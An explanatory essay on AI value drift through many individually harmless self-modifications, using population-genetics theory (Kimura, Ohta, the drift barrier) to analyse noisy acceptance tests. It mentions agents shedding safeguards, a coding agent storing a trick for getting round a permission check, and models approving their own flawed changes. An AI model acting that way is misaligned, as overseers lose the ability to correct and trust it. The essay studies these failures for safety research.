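# Value drift built from many individually harmless self-modifications

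## What is the worry, and what does one need to know first?

In value drift, an AI system's values move cumulatively away from the intended ones without anyone deciding that they should. A system's values here are the priorities it acts on: what it pursues, what it avoids, and which aim it puts first when two conflict. One possible cause is a long series of self-modifications (lasting changes a system makes to itself or its successor) that each look harmless when they come up for approval. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variants become common or rare, has a worked-out theory of a similar process, in which slightly harmful mutations can spread through a whole population even though natural selection works against them.

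Suppose an AI system handles a company's purchasing and is allowed to improve itself. It might rewrite a line of its instructions, add a note to its memory, or swap one tool for a faster one. Before each change takes effect, a safety test runs the old and new versions on the same few hundred tasks, some of which give them a chance to misbehave, such as by paying an invoice without the required approval. If the new version doesn't misbehave noticeably more often than the old one, it replaces the old one and becomes the baseline for the next test. Over a year, the system makes a thousand changes that all pass this test.

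A proposal is a change that has not yet been adopted or rejected. The acceptance test is the rule for deciding whether to adopt it, and the baseline is the version that the test compares it with. The question is how far the last version's values can be from the intended ones if every self-modification in the sequence passed its acceptance test.

For the purchasing system, passing every test gives hardly any assurance about the total change. Each pass supports only the claim that a version is not noticeably worse than the one before, and a thousand passes do not establish that the last version is not noticeably worse than the first. Similarly, a long strip of paint samples can run from white to grey without any shade differing visibly from its neighbour. If the test lets the rate of misbehaviour rise by half a percentage point per revision, two hundred revisions are enough, in the worst case,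 to take the system from never misbehaving to always misbehaving.

If the test instead holds every proposal to a fixed limit, or compares it with the original version, then a pass by the thousandth version is direct evidence about that version, whatever changed along the way. But the evidence covers only what the test measures, and the number of test tasks limits its precision. The system's behavior in situations outside the test could still have changed a lot.

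### What a system of 2026 can change about itself

Most current AI systems are built around a language model. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use leaves unchanged. An agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, has other parts around the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, sorts the parts that can change into the model's parameters (its weights), its memory, its tools and skills, and its workflow, meaning the order of steps and the division of work among several agents. Standing instructions belong on the list too. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the prompts, notes and tool rules around a fixed model, and studies agents that rewrite this text while the weights stay the same.

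The process is much the same whichever part changes. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent works on a task and receives feedback, a proposal mechanism turns the experience into candidate updates, a selection step picks one or none, and a last step writes any chosen update into the system. In a public example of such a loop from March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a coding agent the training script of a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent edited the code, trained the model for about five minutes, kept the edit if the model had become better at predicting text, and otherwise undid it. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster. The small model was not the agent's own successor, so this was not yet self-modification.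 But it shows how narrow an acceptance test can be, since this one used a single measure of one skill and did not check what else the edits might have changed.

Chen and colleagues give a good reason to put a line in a memory file in the same category as a change to the weights. They show how the same sentence, saying that a certain user wants the fastest option even at a higher price, can have wider effects depending on where an agent stores it. In the working notes for one task, it affects that task. As a long-term preference, it personalises later tasks. As a workflow rule, it can steer many later tasks, and as a template for tool use, it can affect purchases and bookings.

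A revision that disappears when the task ends, such as a second draft of an answer, does not count as self-modification. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as changes to the components that govern an agent's own learning and decision-making. That definition covers the most worrying case, in which a system can alter the rule by which it accepts its own edits, but it leaves out the small, routine changes to notes and tools that a theory of accumulation has to include.

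In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August and did none of it fully autonomously, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt and people only supervise, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. In February Claude led less than 1% of the work.

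The estimate is rough. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. A model from the same family as the one doing the work is not an ideal judge of it. Even with a generous allowance for error, though, the estimate shows a steep rise within half a year, and part of this work changes a successor because it shapes the next Claude. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that uncertainty about alignment (the match between a system's values and the intended ones) makes it necessary to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If oversight consists of checking one change at a time, the problem of the thousand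 revisions applies to it too, whether a person or a program does the checking.

### Three things that "harmless" can mean

Some changes, such as renaming a file or correcting a typo in a comment, have no effect on the system's values, and a thousand of them would still have none. These changes can be hard to identify, because a part of a system may seem to do nothing only because another part does the same job. For example, an agent with two separate instructions against using other people's passwords may behave identically after losing one of them, but it then has no backup if it loses the other.

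A change may also do real harm that the rule permits. Few developers would demand zero harm, because test results fluctuate and a rule that rejects every apparent decline would reject most useful changes. For example, So and colleagues count an agent's safeguards as sufficient if it does the forbidden thing, such as logging in with another person's credentials, in at most 5% of the test tasks that offer the opportunity. In one of their runs, an agent lost three safeguards in succession and its rate of harm rose from zero to 2.5%, well inside the limit. Medical statisticians face the same choice when a cheaper drug might be slightly worse than the standard one, and they call the permitted loss a non-inferiority margin. Whoever chose the tolerance can defend it for any single decision, but whether tolerated harm can accumulate depends on the baseline. A fixed ceiling of 5% limits the total,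 but if each version may be slightly worse than the last, the rule limits only the size of each step and the harm can keep growing.

The remaining possibility is harm too small for the test to detect. In the standard set-up of So and colleagues, the agent faces forty tasks per proposal, of which about four offer an opportunity for harm. If a change makes the agent newly misbehave on 5% of such occasions, four of them will reveal it at most 19% of the time. If a change adds new harm on 0.8% of occasions, a rule that rejects a proposal at the first sign of new harm needs about 200 paired runs to catch it 80% of the time. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% takes about 700 runs of each version. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that meets ten thousand such occasions a day would do the forbidden thing eighty times a day.

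Harm that the rule allows and harm that the tests miss look the same in a log that records only "passed", but they need different remedies. More test runs make smaller harms detectable but don't prevent harm that the rule allows. A stricter tolerance forbids more harm, but it is mostly unenforceable without more test runs.

### Value drift, deliberate change and single failures

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe something close to value drift, which they call "intent drift", in which successive updates shift an agent's operational priorities away from its intended goals or constraints. Their example is a research agent that comes to put publishable findings ahead of independent replication, a preference that could arise without any single update containing it. They sensibly require evidence that the altered priorities became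 part of the system's lasting state, or of its update procedure, and influenced later decisions. A study in which a model behaves badly, or behaves differently when its surroundings suggest that someone is watching, does not establish drift across updates.

The clause "that nobody decided on" separates value drift from deliberate value change. A developer who rewrites an assistant's instructions so that it stops giving legal advice has changed its priorities on purpose, can give reasons, and can change them back. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that enough successive modifications will generally misalign an aligned system, even under selection for apparent alignment. They imagine an agent with long-term memory that sometimes reflects on moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values as a result. At other times, it notices that its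 attitude to a subject such as democracy has changed and does not know why. Only the unexplained change is value drift. The revision after reflection may be just as unwelcome to the developers, but it raises the question of who has the authority to decide what the system values.

The purchasing system is an awkward case, because an acceptance test approved every step and a conscientious manager might have signed each one. The result was still not deliberate, because nobody was ever shown the combined effect of the thousand steps, so nobody approved it. The definition also doesn't imply that the result is bad. Human societies moved over generations from accepting slavery to abhorring it, largely without a plan, and few people would now call that decay. The worry about value drift is that values change without anyone having the occasion to judge whether they should.

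Value drift also differs from a single large failure. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that come across the same trick for getting round a permission check. One uses it once and doesn't retain it, so the failure is isolated. The other stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later work, and a model trained on that work may inherit it. This change is lasting and serious, but an investigator can look for the version in which the skill first appeared and restore the one before. When values drift through several hundred tiny steps, there is no such version to find, and undoing any one step recovers almost nothing. Small changes can also add up to a loss that doesn't involve values. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports that an agent's performance declined as it collected rules that had each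 passed validation.

### The vocabulary of genetics

Evolution is the best-studied process in which many small changes meet a filter that reliably stops large harms but often misses small ones. To describe their acceptance tests, So and colleagues already borrow terms from the geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta.

A *mutation* is a change in the inherited material, and it arises regardless of whether it will be useful. *Fitness* is reproductive success, roughly the average number of surviving offspring that carriers of a variant leave. A mutation that causes illness only in old age may therefore hardly lower fitness. Geneticists call a mutation harmful when it lowers fitness, which is a narrower sense than the everyday one. The *selection coefficient* is the relative reproductive advantage or disadvantage that a mutation gives its carrier. With a selection coefficient of minus 0.01,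 carriers leave on average 99 offspring for every 100 that others in the population leave.

That is an average, and real populations depart from averages. A falling rock may kill the beetle with the better genes, while its less fit neighbour happens to have many offspring. *Genetic drift* is the random change in how common a gene variant is, caused by chance differences in who reproduces. It has no preferred direction. Value drift differs because the term refers to an outcome, whatever its cause. It might result from a random process like genetic drift, or from an acceptance test that steadily rewards the wrong thing.

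Most new mutations disappear within a few generations, since they start out in a single individual. A few spread until every member of the population carries them, which is called *fixation*. Once a harmful mutation reaches fixation, selection has no unmutated competitor left to favour, so only a further mutation can repair the damage.

Chance matters less as numbers grow. A fair coin commonly lands heads at least seven times in ten tosses, but practically never at least seven thousand times in ten thousand. A population's headcount can understate the role of chance, however. In a colony of elephant seals, a few bulls father most of the pups, so thousands of animals may pass on their genes as erratically as a much smaller group would. Geneticists correct for this with the *effective population size*, which is the size of an idealised population that would show as much genetic drift as the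 real one. A one per cent disadvantage almost always keeps a mutation from spreading through a population whose effective size is a million. In a population whose effective size is twenty, the same disadvantage is so small that chance outweighs selection, and geneticists call the mutation nearly neutral.

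## How can slightly harmful mutations take over a population?

Suppose a population of bacteria has a constant size N, and one bacterium acquires a neutral mutation, which has no effect on reproduction. Bacteria are haploid, meaning each carries a single copy of its genes. Some family lines die out by chance in every generation, so eventually the whole population will descend from just one of the N bacteria alive today. The mutation's carrier is as likely as any other to be that ancestor, so the mutation has a 1/N probability of reaching fixation, meaning that the whole population carries it.

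If each newborn in a population of N has a probability u of carrying a new neutral mutation, about Nu such mutations arise per generation. Each has a 1/N chance of reaching fixation, and geneticists call a mutation that does so a substitution. The rate of neutral substitution is therefore Nu × 1/N = u, which doesn't depend on population size.

For example, if the neutral mutation rate u is one in a thousand per individual per generation, a population of 100 produces one neutral mutation every ten generations, and one in a hundred of these takes over the population. A population of a million produces a thousand neutral mutations per generation, and one in a million takes over. Both populations therefore average one substitution per thousand generations.

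Neutral change is as fast in a large population as in a small one, even though genetic drift is weaker there. Each successful mutation takes longer to spread through a large population, but far more mutations are spreading at any moment. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) puts the time for a successful neutral mutation to spread at about 4N generations in diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene. For haploids, which carry one copy, this corresponds to 2N, or 200 generations in a population of 100 and two million in a population of a million.

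The result also clashed with what biologists believed. Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two founders of population genetics, thought genetic drift was too slow to matter much in nature. By the middle of the twentieth century, most biologists thought populations already contained so much variation that selection could always act without a new mutation. If so, the mutation rate should hardly affect the speed of evolution, let alone equal it. Sewall Wright had published the neutral result in 1938, but it had little influence until Kimura in 1968, and Jack King and Thomas Jukes in 1969, argued that most changes in proteins are neutral. They argued this partly because any given protein seemed to change at a steady pace. As McCandlish and Stoltzfus explain, a steady pace fits a rate that depends on u alone better than one that also depends on population size and the strength of selection.

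The neutral result holds despite most complications. Lanfear, Kokko and Eyre-Walker (2014), in *Population size and the rate of evolution*, point out that at any position in the genome, only one of the copies present today will be the ancestor of every copy in the distant future. Selection on a neighbouring gene or a population crash may influence which copy that is, but a new neutral mutation still has a 1/N chance of having occurred on it. A large population therefore gives no protection against neutral changes.

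### Kimura's formula

Selection tends to make harmful mutations rarer, but chance can make them either rarer or more common. *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura, 1962) calculates how likely a harmful mutation is to spread through the whole population despite selection.

Let x be the share of the population that carries the mutation, and s its selection coefficient. Over one generation, selection changes x by sx(1 − x) on average. Chance adds a change with variance x(1 − x)/N. Both quantities are largest when half the population carries the mutation and zero when all or none of it does.

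Write F(x) for the probability that a mutation with share x eventually fixes. That probability must equal the average of the probabilities at all the shares the mutation might have one generation later. When the changes per generation are small, this requirement becomes a differential equation:

sx(1 − x) F′(x) + [x(1 − x) / 2N] F″(x) = 0

The factor x(1 − x) cancels, which leaves F″(x) = −2Ns F′(x). A mutation with no carriers cannot fix and one that everybody carries already has, so F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. The solution is

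F(x) = (1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where e is the constant 2.718. A new mutation starts in one individual, so x = 1/N, and its fixation probability is

**(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))**

This version assumes a haploid population whose effective size equals its actual size. Kimura gave the diploid version, in which a new mutation is one copy among 2N and the exponent in the denominator is −4Ns. He noted that the general method also covers haploids. Textbooks use both versions, so their formulas often differ by factors of two.

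The numerator is close to 2s when s is small. It does not contain N, because a rare mutation's fate depends on the luck of its few carriers, however large the population is. For a beneficial mutation in a large population, the denominator is almost 1, so the fixation probability is about 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has only a 2% chance of taking over, and nearly all those that fail die out while they are still rare.

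For a harmful mutation, s is negative, so the numerator and denominator are both negative and their quotient is positive. The denominator grows exponentially in magnitude with N, so the chance of fixation falls steeply as the population gets larger. As s approaches zero, the numerator approaches 2s and the denominator approaches 2Ns, so the quotient approaches 1/N, the chance of fixation for a neutral mutation.

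In a population of 100, a neutral mutation has a 1% chance of fixing, which means spreading to every member. A mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1% (s = −0.001) fixes about 90% as often, so selection barely hinders it. One that reduces fitness by 1% (s = −0.01) still fixes about 32% as often as a neutral mutation, or roughly one time in 316. In a population of 1,000, the same mutation has a fixation probability of about 4 in 100 billion.

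| Selection coefficient | Rate of fixation relative to neutral, N = 100 | Rate of fixation relative to neutral, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 229% | 1,980% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.001 | 90% | 31% |
| −0.01 | 32% | 0.000004% |

When the disadvantage s is small, the rate relative to neutral depends only on s multiplied by the population size N. A tenfold larger population therefore has almost the same effect as a tenfold larger disadvantage, which is why 31% and 32% appear on the table's diagonal.

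When a population's effective size is smaller than its headcount, the effective size determines how often a harmful mutation fixes relative to a neutral one. Suppose a population has 1,000 members but an effective size of only 100. A mutation with s = −0.01 then fixes at nearly a third of the neutral rate, as it would in a population of 100. Using the headcount in the formula would give the wrong result that the mutation almost never fixes.

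The worse variant can also win, even in a large population, when s fluctuates. For example, a mutation may help in wet years and hurt in dry ones. Kimura showed that if the variance of s is more than twice its average, even an unlimited population can lose a variant that is beneficial on average. In his example, the average advantage is a tenth of the variance, and the beneficial variant starts with a 1% share and has about a 3% chance of taking over. Otherwise, the variant that is worse on average takes over.

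### Ohta's nearly neutral theory

The steady pace of protein change had supported the neutral theory, but it also posed a problem for it. The neutral rate u is a rate per generation. Mice go through many generations in the lifetime of one elephant, so neutral mutations should accumulate much faster per year in mice. Yet Kimura and Ohta (1974), in *On Some Principles Governing Molecular Evolution*, reported that, on the evidence of the time, each protein changed at a roughly constant rate per year in different lines of descent, as long as its function and structure stayed the same.

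Tomoko Ohta's explanation began with the formula for fixation probability, which she had studied for her doctoral thesis. As she told Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Ohta 1973*, she knew that this probability changes continuously as a mutation's effect on fitness passes through zero, so the formula sets no boundary between neutral and harmful mutations. Selection opposes some slightly harmful mutations too weakly to stop them, and how many depends on population size. Short-lived mammals tend to have large populations, in which selection removes more of the slightly harmful mutations. Ohta realised that this would partly offset the effect of their shorter generations.

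Suppose two species have the same mutation rate per generation and effective population sizes of 100 and 1,000, and all the mutations have s = −0.001. Per generation, the smaller population accumulates mutations at 90% of the neutral rate and the larger one at 31% (see the table above). If the larger population also breeds three times as fast, then during one generation of the smaller population it accumulates 94% as many mutations as the neutral rate gives in one generation. The two species therefore change at nearly the same rate per year, although their rates per generation differ about threefold.

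Ohta published the argument in *Nature* in 1973, in *Slightly Deleterious Mutant Substitutions in Evolution* ("deleterious" means harmful). What she called the nearly neutral theory holds that many of the genetic differences between species are slightly harmful mutations that spread by chance.

The usual threshold for "nearly neutral" is an effect of about 1/Ne. Lanfear and colleagues give 1/Ne for haploids and 1/2Ne for diploids, and they describe mutations near this value as subject to both selection and chance. Chance determines the fate of mutations well below the threshold, and selection gradually matters more as the effect grows. By Kimura's formula, a harmful mutation with an effect of a tenth of 1/Ne fixes at 90% of the neutral rate. The figure falls to 31% at 1/Ne, 7% at 2/Ne and 0.05% at 5/Ne.

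The threshold depends on the effective population size (Ne), so it changes as Ne changes. If a large population shrinks and stays small for long enough, mutations that selection used to remove begin to fix, even though they are just as harmful as before.

Kimura was not happy with Ohta's idea, she told Sridhar, and she sent off the 1973 paper without showing it to him. At a meeting in France, biophysicists liked the proposal, but population geneticists objected that such tiny selection coefficients could not have any effect and that genes would deteriorate. The formula largely refutes the first objection, since a coefficient of −0.001 does little in a population of 100 but keeps almost every mutation that has it from taking over a population of 10,000.

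The stronger objection was that a population would deteriorate as harmful mutations accumulated. Ohta replied with the example of transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins. Parts of it fold into stems held together by paired building blocks. A mutation in one member of a pair weakens the bond slightly, and a later mutation in the other can restore it. The early mathematical models did not include this kind of repair. They assumed that after each harmful substitution, new mutations were as likely to be harmful as before, and did as much harm. Gillespie, in *On Ohta Hypothesis*, dismissed these "shift models" as biologically unreasonable. His criticism concerns the long-term result of many substitutions, and a single slightly harmful mutation can spread through a whole population whichever model is right.

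By 1974 Kimura had accepted at least part of the idea. One of the five principles in his paper with Ohta is that neutral or very slightly harmful mutations take over a population by chance far more often than definitely advantageous ones do by selection.

Since only lost reproduction counts as harm here, even a lethal mutation can be nearly neutral if it acts late enough in life. *Longevity and the drift barrier* (Lehtonen, 2020) builds on a thought experiment by the biologist Peter Medawar, in which 1,000 test tubes reproduce themselves and 10% break by accident every month. One tube acquires a device that shatters it at the age of 100 months. Only about 3 tubes in 100,000 last that long, so the device reduces a tube's expected number of offspring by about 0.003%. This is far below 1/1,000 (0.1%), so the device can spread through the population by chance.

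Lehtonen derived an equation for the age beyond which even a lethal mutation is nearly neutral. With Medawar's accident rate, that age is about 66 months for an effective population size of 1,000 and about 131 months for a million, so a thousandfold larger population only doubles the age up to which selection can protect its members. Lehtonen's simulations, which dropped some of the simplifying assumptions, such as a constant population size, broadly agreed with the equation.

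### The drift barrier

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch used the same threshold to explain why organisms make errors when copying DNA. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying. Alfred Sturtevant, who first asked why errors persist, suspected that preventing every mutation might be impossible. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) presents Lynch's explanation that selection stops improving accuracy well before errors have almost disappeared.

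Suppose each newborn in a population of 1,000 carries an average of 0.1 new harmful mutations, nearly all of them fatal. A variant of the copying machinery that halves the error rate spares each carrier an average of 0.05 harmful mutations, which gives it an advantage of about 5%. This is fifty times the threshold of 1/1,000, so selection strongly favours the variant. The next halving gives an advantage of only 2.5%, and the one after that 1.25%. After six halvings, the error rate is about 0.0016 harmful mutations per newborn. A seventh would give an advantage of about 0.08%, which is below the threshold, so further improvements in copying spread hardly more often than neutral mutations.

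At this point, selection also barely acts against variants that make copying slightly worse. They can spread through the whole population by chance, and the error rate can rise again until the harm is large enough for selection to act on. Lynch calls this limit on improvement the drift barrier. For a population of 100, the same calculation ends after three halvings, at an error rate of 0.0125. The smaller population remains at about eight times the error rate of the larger one, even though equally good copying machinery is possible in both.

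In *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, James and Jain (2016) calculated how often a variant with a low mutation rate takes over an asexual population with a high one. They then found the mutation rate at which the variant's chance of taking over drops to 1/N, the chance for a neutral variant. When the mutations are strongly harmful, the lowest rate that selection can reach is proportional to 1/N, as in the example above. When the mutations are so mild that Ns is well below 1, it is proportional to 1/N². Preliminary simulations followed both patterns. This limit should be higher in sexual populations, because the reshuffling of genes soon separates a variant that changes the mutation rate from the mutations it has caused or prevented, which weakens selection on the variant.

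### Evidence from mutation rates

If Lynch is right, species with a large effective population size should have low mutation rates, and across very different forms of life they do. De Manuel and colleagues report that the mutation rate per base pair (one "letter" of DNA) per generation is roughly 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with complex cells, which have enormous populations, than in vertebrates.

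Such a large difference is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, the mutation rate for single-celled species is usually measured per cell division, while the rate for animals is measured per sexual generation, which includes many cell divisions. This is consistent with the theory, because selection acts on the number of mutations that offspring inherit. But the gap overstates how much more accurately a single-celled organism copies its DNA each time. Second, researchers commonly estimate effective population size by dividing genetic diversity by the mutation rate, so if they overestimate a species' mutation rate, they underestimate its population size. This can produce some of the correlation, but such errors are unlikely to add up to a factor of several hundred.

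Large populations and low mutation rates might also go together for other reasons, since species such as yeast and horses differ in many ways besides population size. One rival explanation is that greater accuracy in copying DNA requires more resources, such as time or energy. Selection would then reduce the mutation rate only until the drawbacks of further accuracy outweighed the benefits, and chance would play no essential part.

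The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* is the most extreme exception to the pattern. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Repeat-induced point mutation in Neurospora crassa causes the highest known mutation rate*, sequenced parents and offspring and found about 137 new mutations per genome in each sexual generation. Per base pair, this is about a hundred times the highest rate known from any other cellular organism. They attribute at least 93% of the mutations to a defence that heavily mutates repeated stretches of DNA, which disables genetic parasites that copy themselves around the genome. When the mould grows asexually, its genes mutate at about the same rate as those of other fungi. Its DNA-copying machinery therefore seems ordinary, and the extra mutations are probably a drawback of the defence. The drift barrier limits how low selection can push a mutation rate, but a species such as *Neurospora*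 can stay far above that limit for other reasons.

The case for the drift barrier is much weaker among vertebrates. De Manuel and colleagues collected mutation rate estimates from families of sequenced animals, most of them vertebrates. Generation times in their sample differ about a thousandfold, yet nearly all the rates lie between one and ten mutations per billion base pairs per generation. Effective population sizes vary less among vertebrates than across all of life, so the theory implies smaller differences in mutation rate, which are hard to tell apart from noise. The number of mutations a child inherits depends heavily on the father's age, and many studies cover only a few families. Researchers may also adjust their filters until the result looks reasonable, which would make species appear more alike than they are.

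Lanfear and colleagues had already doubted how much the drift barrier explains. They noted that the total rate of harmful mutation is much higher than the theory predicts, and that differences in generation time could outweigh the barrier's modest effects on rates per year.

De Manuel and colleagues discuss a proposal by Zhu and colleagues that some variants may add mutations per year of life rather than per generation, which would reconcile the barrier with the narrow range. Suppose one species has generations ten times as long as another's and a tenth of its effective population size. In the smaller population, a variant must be ten times as harmful before selection can effectively remove it. But a variant that adds one mutation per year also adds ten times as many before its carrier reproduces, and so does ten times the damage. The two effects cancel, and both species end up with the same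 mutation rate per generation.

In reality the cancellation would be only approximate, because it depends on how closely generation time and population size are correlated. It also requires that species have similar amounts of DNA in which a mutation can do harm. That is roughly true of animals, whose amount of protein-coding DNA varies only about twofold, excluding species that recently duplicated their whole genome. The few known variants that raise mutation rates in mammals are very rare, which does support selection on those rates, as rarity is expected if selection keeps removing such variants. However, these variants have effects large enough for researchers to find, while the drift barrier concerns variants with effects too small for selection to remove.

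## How well does this theory describe a system that approves its own updates?

When mutations are rare enough, each one either takes over the population or disappears before the next arrives. Almost all members are then genetically alike at any moment, and the population's history is a series of replacements. A system that tests one proposed change at a time has the same kind of history, because each changed version either replaces the current one or is rejected.

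Geneticists call this regime "strong selection, weak mutation". Paixão, Pérez Heredia and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, turned it into a search algorithm by using Kimura's fixation probability as an acceptance rule. The algorithm makes a random change to its current solution, computes the difference in fitness, and adopts the change with the same probability that a mutation with that effect would take over a population of size N. It adopts every change when N = 1, and only improvements as N approaches infinity. For values of N in between, it adopts some harmful changes and rejects many useful ones.

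Paixão and colleagues derive a formula for how well the rule separates harm from benefit. A harmful change with selection coefficient −s passes e^(−2(N−1)s) times as often as a beneficial change with coefficient +s, where N is the population size. For an effect of 1%, the harmful change passes about 14% as often as the beneficial one in a population of 100, and about two billionths as often in a population of 1,000.

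Suppose a solution consists of 1,000 switches, each of which adds 1% to fitness when set correctly, and every mutation flips one switch at random. Once most switches are right, most flips are harmful, so even a low acceptance rate for harmful flips matters. With N = 100, gains and losses balance when about 120 switches are wrong. Paixão and colleagues proved that the algorithm sets every switch correctly reasonably fast if 2Ns is a little above the natural logarithm of the number of switches, which here requires N to be about 350. If 2Ns falls short of the logarithm by a constant factor, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of switches.

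A similar threshold applies to a simpler rule, which adopts any candidate that scores at least as well as the current solution in a noisy measurement. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) reports that this rule still solves the switch problem efficiently if the variance of the measurement error is at most 1/(4 log n), where n is the number of switches and each contributes one unit to the score. For 1,000 switches, the typical error can be about a fifth of a unit. Modest precision is therefore enough when every mistake lowers the score by several times the typical error, but value drift is a worry because a mistake may lower it by only a small fraction of that error.

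| Population genetics | System that approves its own updates |
|---|---|
| Mutation | Proposal |
| Selection coefficient (s) | True change in the tested value (Δ) |
| Fixation | Adoption as the current version |
| Fixation probability | Probability of passing the acceptance test |
| Effective population size (Ne) | Precision of the test (1/σ, where σ is its standard error) |
| Luck in who reproduces | Luck in the choice of test tasks and in how each version happens to behave on them |

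### The acceptance probability of a noisy test

Let Δ be the true change that a proposal makes to the tested value, with improvements counted as positive. The test measures Δ with standard error σ, the typical gap between the measured change and the true one. The proposal passes if the measured change is at least a threshold τ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the measured change is Δ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal random number. The proposal passes when Δ + σZ ≥ τ, or equivalently when Z ≥ (τ − Δ)/σ. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, the probability of this is

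**Φ((Δ − τ)/σ)**

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x.

Suppose the purchasing system has a safety score from 0 to 100. The test compares each proposal with the latest version, with a standard error of 1 point, and passes any proposal that scores at least as well (σ = 1, τ = 0). Every proposal would lower the true score by 0.02 points. Since Φ(−0.02) is 0.492, about 49% of the proposals pass, compared with 50% if they were harmless. Out of 1,000 proposals, the system adopts about 492 and loses about 9.8 points. Although each decision is close to a coin toss, the total loss is predictable, falling between 9.2 and 10.5 points in 95% of such sequences.

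A reviewer who read the log of these tests one entry at a time would see only improvements, because only proposals with a measured change of zero or more pass. Their average measured change is about +0.8 points, and the entries add up to a gain of roughly 390 points on a 100-point scale. Anyone who did this sum would realise that the entries are mostly noise.

Larger harms pass less often but cost more when they do. With the same test, 100 proposals of a given size have these effects:

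| True cost of each proposal (points) | Share that pass | Expected loss from 100 proposals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 4.6 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 17 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.4 |

Proposals do the most total damage when the harm from each is about three-quarters of the standard error, small enough that they often pass but large enough to matter. Kimura's formula gives almost the same pattern. For a fixed supply of mutations, a population loses the most fitness to those with a disadvantage of about 0.8/Ne, close to the nearly neutral threshold.

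The standard error therefore corresponds to 1/Ne, and the match is close for small effects. If a loss of one point counts as a selection coefficient of −0.01, a test with a standard error of one point separates small harms from equally small benefits about as well as a population of 80. For large harms, the test is stricter than the population. In a similar result from physics, *Stochastic Annealing* shows that accepting changes by the sign of a noisy estimate closely resembles the random behaviour of a system at a fixed temperature, with the standard error controlling the temperature.

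A population ten times as large can remove harms a tenth as big, but a tester needs a hundred times as many tasks for a tenfold gain in precision, because averaging r independent measurements only divides the standard error by the square root of r. On a test that each version passes about half the time, estimating the difference between two versions with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 tasks per version, if their results are independent. To reject 98% of the proposals that lower the pass rate by 0.02 points, a tester would need about 50 million tasks per version. A higher threshold would also reject more of these harmful proposals, along with more of the useful ones.

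### Harm that more testing does not catch

In genetics, harm means lost reproduction, so selection acts on all of it, however weakly. An acceptance test measures only what its designers chose to include. If a proposal makes the purchasing system more willing to mislead suppliers, but no test task involves suppliers, Δ in the formula is zero regardless of the real damage. With a threshold of zero, the proposal then has a 50% chance of passing, however small the standard error is. A larger population likewise doesn't protect against neutral mutations, but those mutations don't reduce reproduction, whereas a change with no effect on the test score can still be disastrous.

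The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero. They may not if the same model writes and judges the proposals, because an error that led it to propose a bad change can also lead it to approve that change. Suppose this shared error adds half a point to every measured change. A proposal that actually lowers the score by 0.02 points then passes 68% of the time when the standard error is one point, and practically always when testing on more tasks reduces the standard error to a tenth of a point. Reusing the same tasks for every proposal causes a related problem, because a change that happens to suit those tasks will look good every time the system repeats the test.

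Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, analyses systems that generate attempts, score them and update themselves on the result. He proves that their capability can be expected to rise if generation and scoring have little enough noise relative to how closely the internal scores match the real goal. Go meets this condition easily because its rules determine who has won. When a model scores its own open-ended work, the scoring tends to be as noisy as the work, and he concludes that self-correction then typically fails. His condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it concerns capability. The difficulty is probably greater for values, because no rules like those of Go determine whether a purchasing agent has become less honest.

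### Designed changes, exact copies and human breeders

Unlike mutations, the changes that engineers and AI systems propose usually have a purpose. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich consider this the most important difference between biological evolution and AI development. They were responding to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AI systems selfish and power-seeking.

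Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. But they follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and AI development is far from the typical biological case on most of them. A new system can differ greatly from its predecessor, and developers copy good ideas from unrelated systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Intelligent agents also choose both which variants to produce and which to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of which to keep more consequential, and compare it to dog breeding, which is as ruthless as selection in the wild but has made many dogs meek and obedient.

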